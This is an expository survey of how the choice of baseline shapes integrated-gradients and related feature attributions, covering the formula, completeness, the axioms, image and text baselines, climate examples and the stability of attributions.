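# Choosing the baseline for attribution methods in neural networks

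## How integrated gradients compares an input with a baseline

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the label "fireboat" for a photograph or the rejection of a loan application. An attribution method gives each input feature (each pixel or each field on the loan form) a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to the output. Developers use attributions to find faults in their models, and a doctor could use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

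Integrated gradients (IG) is among the best-known methods of this kind. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on networks for images, text and chemistry. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still describes IG as a "gold standard", but calls its dependence on the baseline its most notable practical limitation.

The baseline is a second input, which the user picks. IG takes the network's output at the input being explained, subtracts its output at the baseline, and divides the difference among the features. For images, the baseline is often a completely black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the comparison by the way people assign blame, which involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. But there is no single way to define the absence of a pixel or a blood-pressure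 reading. Two reasonable baselines can give quite different attributions for the same network and input, and researchers have not settled on a rule for choosing between them.

### Gradients and saturation

A natural first attempt at attribution uses the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra euro adds more to the final capital if it goes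 into the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the final capital and the second for 100. Multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested gives these contributions, which are already relative to a baseline of having invested nothing.

Neural networks are not linear, and their gradients differ from place to place. Gradients mislead most where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single variable,

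$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Up to x = 1 the output equals x; from there on it stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and multiplying by the input does not help, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Yet the output at x = 0 is 0 and the output at x = 2 is 1, and x is the only thing that could have made the difference.

This flatness around an input is called saturation. Removing features one at a time can also fail to detect it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, both partial derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 changes nothing because the other alone keeps the output at its maximum.

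### The formula

IG gets around saturation by collecting gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. For feature i, input x and baseline x′,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ gives the points on a straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. It equals the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. With a black baseline, the points in between are dimmer copies of the photograph. The integral averages the partial derivative for feature i over this path, and the attribution is that average multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the feature's input value and its baseline value.

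In the one-variable example with baseline x′ = 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The function's slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. IG multiplies this average by the distance, 2, and gives x an attribution of 1, whereas the gradient gave 0.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

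In the example, 5 steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the sum is the gradient at the input multiplied by the input, the quantity that failed above.

Integrated gradients (IG) solves the saturation problem only if the baseline is placed so that the path to the input leaves the region where the function is flat. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input (0, 0), where both the output and the gradient are 0. With a baseline of (−1, −1), the function is flat along the whole path, so IG assigns zero to both features. With a baseline of (2, 2), where the output is 2, IG assigns −1 to each feature.

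### Completeness

The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is completeness, and its proof takes a few lines. Write $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at each point of the path, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum over features of each partial derivative times the speed of that feature. On a straight line that speed is the constant $x_i - x'_i$, so

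$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and each term on the right into one feature's IG score.

Networks built from ReLUs have kinks where no derivative exists. The original paper required only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this condition is too weak to guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase function meets it and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under conditions that suit ordinary networks, namely that the function's steepness has an upper limit and the path does not run along a kink.

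Because of completeness, the scores have the same unit as the model's output. If f is a probability, a feature with an attribution of 0.3 accounts for an increase of 0.3 in the probability relative to the baseline. Users can also check the calculation by adding up the scores and comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′). If the two disagree, they can take more steps. Completeness doesn't help them choose a baseline, because the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′) for any x′.

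### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the model, and tests that alter the image add artefacts of their own. So they listed properties that any attribution method ought to have. Besides completeness, these include:

- implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions;
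- dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets zero;
- linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.

The 2017 paper claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a curve from baseline to input, have all of these properties. The choice of curve affects how the total is split between features. For $f = x_1x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas show that the attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it, so bending the curve moves credit from one feature to the other while the sum stays at 1. The 2017 paper singled out the straight line by also requiring symmetry, which means that two features must get equal scores if they are interchangeable in the function and have the same value as each other in both the input and the baseline.

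Both uniqueness claims have counterexamples. Lerma and Lucas built paths that are straight wherever the symmetry condition applies and curved elsewhere, though they call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with further axioms. One forbids negative scores when the output can only rise on the way from baseline to input. Another, affine scale invariance, requires that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the attributions. Among path methods in which no feature reverses direction along the path, IG is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

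All these results concern a rule that takes the baseline as given, along with the input and the model. They hold whether the baseline is a black image, a white one or a photograph of a microscope, so they cannot be used to rank baselines. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that the axioms determine how to divide the credit once a path is fixed, and that choosing the baseline and the path is a separate modelling problem.

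The temperature example shows that the axioms give little help in choosing a baseline. Affine scale invariance keeps attributions the same only if the baseline is converted along with the input. Someone who enters zero as the baseline in both programs compares today's temperature with 0 °C in one and with 0 °F (about −18 °C) in the other. The two sets of attributions differ, even though both satisfy every axiom. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) raises the same objection to all-zero baselines for tabular data, where the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

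### One input, several baselines

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1) to show how two attributions can differ without either being wrong. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$.

From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. Each partial derivative averages 0.5 along the path and each distance is 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). From the baseline (0, 1), with the same model and input, the second feature already has its final value, so its distance and attribution are both 0. The partial derivative for $x_1$ equals 1 along the whole path, so the attributions are (1, 0). The table adds two more baselines.

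| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Changing the baseline can even flip the sign of a score. From (2, 0), $x_1$ has to decrease to reach the input, which lowers the product, so its attribution is negative. Each row correctly explains the change in output from its own baseline to the input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this in IG's favour because an explicit baseline makes the comparison clear. That is fair as long as the user has a comparison in mind, but a user who accepts a software default may not know which comparison it makes.

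### References in DeepLIFT and Shapley methods

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, also needs a baseline, called the reference input. It records each neuron's response to the reference, then works backwards from the output, sharing out the differences between the actual and reference responses. At each ReLU it uses the average slope between the two responses instead of the slope at the input, which is why Ancona and colleagues describe it as a one-step approximation of IG. Like IG's scores, DeepLIFT's are meant to add up to the difference in output. To choose the reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used zeros for handwritten digits, whose background is black. For DNA sequences they either used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence.

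Shapley-value methods come from cooperative game theory. They add features one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average over all possible orders. This requires evaluating the model with some features missing, which most models cannot do directly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore fills in the missing features with an expectation over data, so SHAP values start from the model's average prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) studies a version that takes the missing values from a single baseline, and notes that being able to choose the baseline can be useful. For example, when explaining why a bank refused someone a loan, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, so all the attribution goes to features the applicant could change.

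Researchers who study the inside of language models also have to choose a baseline. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces which internal connections make a model overstate its confidence, using a variant of IG because plain gradients saturate. Its baseline is a corrupted prompt, and the path runs from that prompt to the clean one.

### What the 2017 paper asked of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline with a near-zero score for the output in question. If f(x′) is close to 0, completeness makes the attributions add up to roughly f(x), so a reader can treat them as shares of the prediction without considering the baseline. Checking the score takes one run of the network. The requirement is weak, though, because three of the four baselines in the table have an output of exactly 0 and still give three different sets of attributions.

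The paper gives adversarial examples, inputs with tiny, deliberate changes that fool a network, as the reason a zero score isn't enough for a baseline. A doctored picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but as a baseline it would leave traces of itself in the attributions for an elephant photograph. The baseline should therefore also convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect only properties of the input.

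The paper offers no test for this condition. It accepts a black image because a person sees no object in it, and it also accepts an image of pure noise. It leans towards black partly because the resulting pictures may show edges more cleanly. For text, it recommends an all-zero embedding, an embedding being the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. No real word has that embedding, so the paper can't appeal to human perception. It argues instead that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. Even for images, a baseline that looks empty to a person may not be neutral in the formula. If a pixel is black in the photograph, then $x_i - x'_i = 0$ against a black baseline, and IG gives the pixel a score of zero however much the network relied on it.

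## What counts as an absent feature, and what fixed baselines hide

A black pixel scoring zero against a black baseline is one example of a wider problem. A baseline should represent the input with its features absent, but most neural networks cannot take an input with a feature missing. A network for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, for instance, takes exactly 150,528 numbers. To "remove" a pixel, the user has to replace its values with other values, which the network processes like any others.

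Absence is clearly defined in cooperative game theory, the source of Shapley values. A player is either in a coalition or out of it, and the game defines a payoff for every coalition. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) contrasts this with neural networks and argues that every baseline assumes something about what it means for a feature to be missing. Someone who replaces missing pixels with black assumes that black carries no information. That may be true of the border of a medical scan, but in a photograph of a black dog, the black pixels carry information about the dog.

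### The blood-sugar example

The same article imagines a model that has correctly learned from health records that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The article describes an all-zero baseline as common practice, but zero is a strange stand-in for a missing blood sugar reading, because a level of zero would be fatal. If a patient did have a level of zero, IG with this baseline would give blood sugar an attribution of zero, since the patient's value equals the baseline's.

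A toy risk score makes the arithmetic visible. Let s be blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, and let the risk be

$$r(s) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(70 - s)}{70},$$

which is 1 at s = 0 and falls steadily to 0 at s = 70, where it stays. For a patient at 0 and a baseline of 0, the attribution is 0 although the risk is at its maximum. With a baseline of 100, an ordinary reading, the distance is −100. The slope is −1/70 over 70% of the path and 0 over the rest, so it averages −0.01, and the attribution is 1. Blood sugar now gets all the blame.

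The zero baseline also distorts the scores of healthy patients, which matters more in practice because no living patient has a blood sugar level of zero. A patient at 100 gets an attribution of −1, as if their blood sugar strongly protected them. The score is correct as a comparison with a fatal level, but few doctors would want that comparison.

### Why a feature at its baseline value scores zero

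The zero score comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in IG's formula, and any method with such a factor has the same blind spot. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, state this for a whole family of methods. Suppose an explanation has the form

$$\phi(f, x, x') = (x - x') \otimes K(f, x, x'),$$

where ⊗ multiplies feature by feature and K can be any function. Then $x_i = x'_i$ implies $\phi_i = 0$, even if feature i is the main reason for the prediction. They call such explanations biased to the reference value, and show that IG, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all have this form.

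LRP passes the output back through the network and, at each neuron, divides it among the incoming connections in proportion to their contributions. An input of zero contributes nothing along any connection, so it receives no attribution. LRP therefore has a baseline of zero, even though its users never choose one.

The result does not depend on the details of IG. Hsieh and colleagues prove it for Shapley values with a single baseline as well, where swapping a feature's value for an identical one leaves the output unchanged. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, describe attribution in general as dividing the difference in output according to the difference in each feature. With $\Delta_i = x'_i - x_i$, they approximate the change in output by

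$$f(x') - f(x) \approx \sum_i f_i \Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i f_{ii}\Delta_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j,$$

where $f_i$, $f_{ii}$ and $f_{ij}$ are first and second derivatives at the input. Every term that involves feature i contains $\Delta_i$. A feature that doesn't change between baseline and input has no term to collect, which is why these authors list unbiased baseline selection among their three principles for a good attribution.

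A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline cannot explain why their outputs differ, and nobody wants an attribution method to highlight missing features. The zero score misleads only when the baseline value is itself informative. For example, black is a natural baseline for handwritten digits drawn in white on a black background, but black pixels can also help to identify the digit. The empty space at the upper left of a 7 helps to make it a 7, because a white stroke there would turn it into a 9. IG with a black baseline always gives those pixels a score of zero. Hsieh and colleagues found that IG and several other methods mainly highlighted the white strokes, while their own method, which looks for the pixels where small changes most easily alter the label, also highlighted the empty space.

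### The fixed baselines for images

Each fixed baseline has its own blind spot, and a strip of nine grey-scale pixels shows most of them. The strip has three black pixels (0), then three grey (0.4), then three white (1), and 0.4 is also the average brightness of the training images. The table gives $x_i - x'_i$ for four of the pixels. The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours.

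| Baseline | Middle black pixel | Middle grey pixel | Middle white pixel | White pixel next to grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| White | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Training mean | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blurred | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Maximum distance | −1 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |

A black baseline sets every pixel to zero, on the assumption that black means nothing is there. Black pixels therefore get zero attribution, and dark pixels get less than bright ones with the same average gradient. In the table, the white pixel scores two and a half times as much as the grey one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a correctly classified photograph of a killer whale, in which IG left the black parts of the animal unmarked. If the baseline is another colour, IG overlooks the parts of the object that have that colour instead.

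A mean baseline replaces each feature with its average over the training data. This treats a typical value as uninformative, so it hides features that matter but have typical values. Users can also choose this baseline by accident. Many programs standardise each input feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes an all-zero baseline a mean baseline.

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The idea comes from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who used blurring to delete parts of a picture, and it fits the intuition that a blurred object is hard to recognise. Using this baseline assumes that information lies in fine detail. Inside an evenly coloured area the blurred value equals the original, so IG gives more attribution to edges and textures than to smooth surfaces. If the object is already out of focus, blurring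 barely changes it, and it gets little attribution. The user also has to choose the width of the blur, since a narrow one leaves the object recognisable.

The maximum-distance baseline avoids the blind spot by setting each pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther away, so dark pixels become white and bright ones become black. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range. However, the baseline resembles a harsh photographic negative, in which the outline of the object may still be clear. It contains a lot of information about the image, so it is hard to defend as a representation of absent features.

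Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value from the full range, on the assumption that a random image contains no objects. It favours no particular colour, but it hides some pixels by chance. For most brightness values, the random value has a one in ten chance of landing within 0.05 of the original, so about a tenth of the pixels in a grey-scale image lose nearly all their attribution. A second draw hides a different tenth. Averaging over many draws reduces this problem but requires more computation.

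A Gaussian noise baseline adds a random amount to each pixel of the image itself, usually small and occasionally large. The difference $x_i - x'_i$ is then the noise with its sign reversed, except at pixels where the noise would leave the valid range. With little noise, the baseline is a slightly grainy copy of the photograph and nothing is absent, but as the noise increases, the baseline approaches uniform noise. Uniform and Gaussian noise are also both independent across pixels, whereas neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike.

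### Demonstrations on corrupted photographs

In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) looked for these effects on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with standard corruptions such as blur, noise and altered brightness. They paired each popular baseline with corruptions that should expose its weakness.

For the black baseline, Choi and colleagues changed the brightness or saturation of the images. IG then failed to pick out dark parts of the objects, including the hull of a boat and the top of a boot, which they call a colour bias. They note that this also affects nearly black pixels, which need a disproportionately large gradient to get a noticeable score. For the blurred baseline they used out-of-focus images, and the heatmaps became too smooth to show meaningful features, which they call a texture bias. With a noise baseline and noisy images, neighbouring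 pixels on the same object got wildly different scores, a frequency bias.

This evidence consists of selected images and their heatmaps, with no count of how often each failure occurs. Corrupting a photograph can also change which pixels the network relies on, so the baseline isn't always the cause of a poor heatmap. The colour and texture examples are still convincing, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ predicts them. The noise example is weaker evidence for a link between baseline and corruption, since a single noise baseline gives scattered scores on clean photographs too. Choi and colleagues use the demonstrations to argue against fixed baselines altogether, and propose finding a baseline by making a copy of the network partly unlearn the image.

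### Text and language models

For text, the usual alternatives to the all-zero embedding are the padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length, and the mask token, which replaces a word during training so that the model learns to predict it.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that IG showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering model, and suggests that the zero-embedding baseline was the main reason. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) first replaced some tokens with a zero vector while continuing to train language models, and the gradients often exploded. Using the average of all token embeddings instead solved the problem. The experiment didn't involve attribution, but it suggests that a zero vector can be far from neutral for a language model.

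*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against using the padding token as a baseline because its embedding is never trained and may happen to lie close to a real word. The mask token has stood in for many different words, so ideally its embedding is about equally close to all of them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask, but because training may have changed the padding embedding. It reports that the model's output was 0.05 for a text of 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for one of 25 padding tokens. With 100 tokens the outputs were 0.07 and 1.12, but with a single token they were 1.36 and 1.40. So even the mask needs a longer text to come close to the near-zero score that Sundararajan and colleagues asked for.

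Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They tested zero, mask, padding and mean embeddings on four collections of texts, using a model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The choice made little difference, but the mask did consistently worst when they removed or kept the highest-scoring words and measured the change in output. They chose zero, partly because it gave the lowest model output at almost every text length. The two papers that favour the mask compared it with padding, so they give no reason to prefer it to zero. Users can measure the output at each candidate baseline in a few runs of their own model, which seems safer than reusing a choice made for another model.

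The case for the mask is stronger in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding as its baseline because the model has learned during training to treat it as "no information at this position". The paper adds that autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time, have no trained equivalent, and that zero embeddings and padding are off-distribution inputs for them. Even in a diffusion model, the points on the path between the mask embedding and a word's embedding are unlike the inputs used in training, which include only the two ends.

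Masking also lets users remove one part of a text and keep the rest. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the baseline masks the prompt but keeps the tokens generated so far. The attributions then add up to the effect of inserting the prompt at that step, which is a clearer comparison than using an empty text.

Studies of other language models often use conventional baselines. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which examines models that take both pictures and text, replaces the picture with a black image and the user's words with padding tokens, or with end-of-text tokens if the model has no padding token. It leaves the surrounding template unchanged, so the template receives no attribution. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses a software library's default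 baseline for IG. For a related method that scores inner layers, it replaces every token's ID with 0. An ID is a token's position in the vocabulary, so this baseline repeats whichever token comes first, which in GPT-2's vocabulary is the exclamation mark.

### Physical systems

In a physical system, scientists can check whether a baseline is a state that could occur. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* does this for Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. In the long run, the system's state stays on a butterfly-shaped set with two lobes, called the attractor. The researchers trained a network to forecast the state a short time ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999 on test data.

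Both of the usual baselines are problematic here. The all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium off the attractor, so a comparison with it explains departures from a state the system never visits. The mean state may never occur either, because the average of points on two lobes can fall in the space between them. Even when the baseline and the input are both physically possible, the points on the path between them may not be.

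The study also shows that a baseline near the input can hide important variables. Near the centre of the attractor, a small nudge decides which lobe the system enters next. The plain gradient was largest there, but IG with the mean state as its baseline gave all three variables little importance. The gradient measures the effect of small nudges, whereas IG accounts for the difference from the mean state, so IG with this baseline is a poor way to find the system's tipping points.

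Because the equations are known, the researchers could replace the network's gradients with exact physical ones and compute what each type of explanation should look like. They did this for IG and for gradient times input, whose baseline is zero. The sizes of the network's attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical version of the same type (excluding one variant of LRP), but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the physical version of the other type. The baseline may not explain the whole gap, since the two types also differ in whether they follow a path. But a low correlation between two explanations doesn't necessarily mean that either misrepresents the network.

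### Baselines as questions

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) see this dependence as an advantage. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, they argue that attribution has no single solution and that different baselines let scientists ask different questions. Their network takes a map of one year's temperatures from a climate simulation and estimates the global average temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, leaving out natural fluctuations. It estimated 15.4 °C for the simulated year 2022, and they explained that estimate relative to each of four baselines.

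| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Midlatitude land and ocean, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, North Pacific and Southern Ocean |

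The zero baseline mostly shows that the network has learned that the tropics are warm. The 1850–1880 baseline shows which regions the network used to tell 2022 from a cooler past, which is probably closer to what a climate scientist wants to know. The Himalayas matter a great deal with the 1850–1880 baseline and much less with the zero baseline.

A large difference from the baseline can give a feature a high score only if the network responds to that feature. With the 2025 baseline, for example, the simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern Pacific, so temperatures there differed clearly from those of 2022, but the attributions did not highlight the region. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat the pattern as natural variability.

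They repeated the analysis with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and got almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same. Comparing one method's map for the zero baseline with the other's map for the 1850–1880 baseline would have wrongly suggested that the methods disagreed. The practical advice is to report the baseline with the attributions, which geoscientists at the time typically didn't do.

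Climate scientists often have a comparison in mind, but someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "elephant" usually doesn't. Mamalakis and colleagues accept this difference and argue that in classification the other classes already supply the alternatives, so one baseline should be enough if it contains no information and makes all classes equally likely. Fixed baselines don't guarantee that. Choi and colleagues point out that networks trained on blurred or noisy copies of their images can be as confident about a blurred or lightly noised baseline as about the original, or even more confident. If the confidence is 0.9 for both the baseline and the original, completeness forces the attributions to add up to zero.

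## What it means for a baseline to be stable

"Instability" can mean several problems, and a baseline can do well on one and badly on another. A baseline that comes from a random draw or a search can change between runs, and the attributions change with it. A black baseline avoids this because it is always the same image, though it gives little or no attribution to dark pixels. Even with a fixed baseline, the attributions can depend on the number of steps taken along the path from the baseline to the input, or on imperceptible noise in the input image.

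| What changes | What stays the same | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The number of integration steps | Model, input and baseline | Completeness gap, or the change in each score when the steps double |
| The input, by a tiny amount | Model, prediction and rule for the baseline | Rank correlation, top-k overlap or the largest change in the scores |
| The seed or starting point of a search | Model, input and search method | Rank correlation or top-k overlap between runs |
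| The baseline, for example from black to blurred | Model and input | The same measures between baselines, or results on a test |

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed scores and f(x) − f(x′), and it should be zero. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two attributions rank the features, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common.

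### The number of steps

The step error has an upper limit that takes a few lines to derive. Write d = x − x′ and, as in the proof of completeness, let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha d)$ be the output along the path. IG needs the integral of $g'(\alpha) = \nabla f \cdot d$. The computer divides the path into B steps and uses the value of $g'$ at the end of each one. How wrong this is depends on how fast $g'$ changes, which is

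$$g''(\alpha) = d^{\top} H d,$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. Let λ be an upper limit on the norm of H along the path, meaning that the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance. Then $|g''| \le \lambda\|d\|^2$. At a point t before the end of a step, $g'$ differs from the value in the sum by at most $\lambda\|d\|^2 t$. Each step has length 1/B, so it contributes an error of at most

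$$\int_0^{1/B} \lambda \|d\|^2\, t\, dt = \frac{\lambda\|d\|^2}{2B^2}.$$

Adding up the B steps gives

$$\text{completeness gap} \le \frac{\lambda\|x - x'\|^2}{2B}.$$

The same limit holds for the error in any single score, because one factor ‖d‖ then becomes $|x_i - x'_i|$, which is no larger.

For example, λ = 1 for the product $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). The squared distance from the baseline (0, 0) is 2, so the bound is 1/B. With 10 steps, the scores add up to 1.1 instead of 1, an error equal to the bound. The baseline (0.5, 0.5) is half as far away, and its bound and actual error are both a quarter as large. If curvature stays the same, doubling the distance to the baseline requires four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

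Choi and colleagues use a bound of this form to argue for nearby baselines and paths with low curvature. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) applies the bound to each segment of a path. It also cautions that the bound depends on how smooth the model is along the path, and that the model is not necessarily smoother along a path that stays close to real data.

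In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at kinks, so no finite λ holds on a path that crosses one. But each kink affects only the step that contains it, so the error still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/B. In the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the error was 0.2 with 5 steps and 0.04 with 25.

For large networks λ is usually unknown, so users have to find out by trial how many steps are enough. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. The completeness gap levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. It varied more for Qwen, so the paper used 1,000 steps for that model.

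The individual scores can be wrong even when the gap is small, because their errors can cancel. For example, for $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, which also add up to the required zero. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the scores one by one would reveal the error.

### Tiny changes to the input

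In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, one of the best-known demonstrations of this kind of instability, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for hard-to-see changes to a photograph that would alter the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the highlighted area in a picture of a trailer truck from the truck to a cloud above it.

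Random noise of the same size was enough to disturb the scores. For all three methods (plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG), the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels. That is still far more than the roughly 2% expected by chance in an image of about 50,000 pixels, and the maps kept their broad shape. Top-k overlap is a strict measure for images, since it counts a highlight that moves by one pixel as a complete miss. The deliberate attacks disturbed the scores much more, though IG was the hardest of the three to attack.

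Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Their algorithm adjusts the image by gradient descent, penalizing both differences from the target map and changes in the network's outputs. They could give a picture of a dog the attribution map of a cat, or make the map spell out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six attribution methods, including IG, with 100 images for each. No predicted label changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

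Both papers identify curvature as the cause. If the input moves by a small δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so when H is large, a small move can change the gradient's direction a lot even if the output stays the same. All the inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a smooth network, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved along the surface.

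For IG the baseline matters too. Suppose the baseline is fixed and the input moves by δ. The point at position α on the path then moves by αδ, which is half of δ on average, so the average gradient changes by at most λ‖δ‖/2. The distance x − x′ also changes by δ. If G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and λ holds for the whole region between the old path and the new one, the two effects together give

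$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x + \delta) - \mathrm{IG}(x)\| \le \left(G + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x - x'\|\right)\|\delta\|.$$

Greater curvature and distance therefore also make a baseline less stable. A blurred baseline, or one found by search, may change with the input, which changes the attributions further. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses a single-layer model and finds that IG's stability depends mainly on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights.

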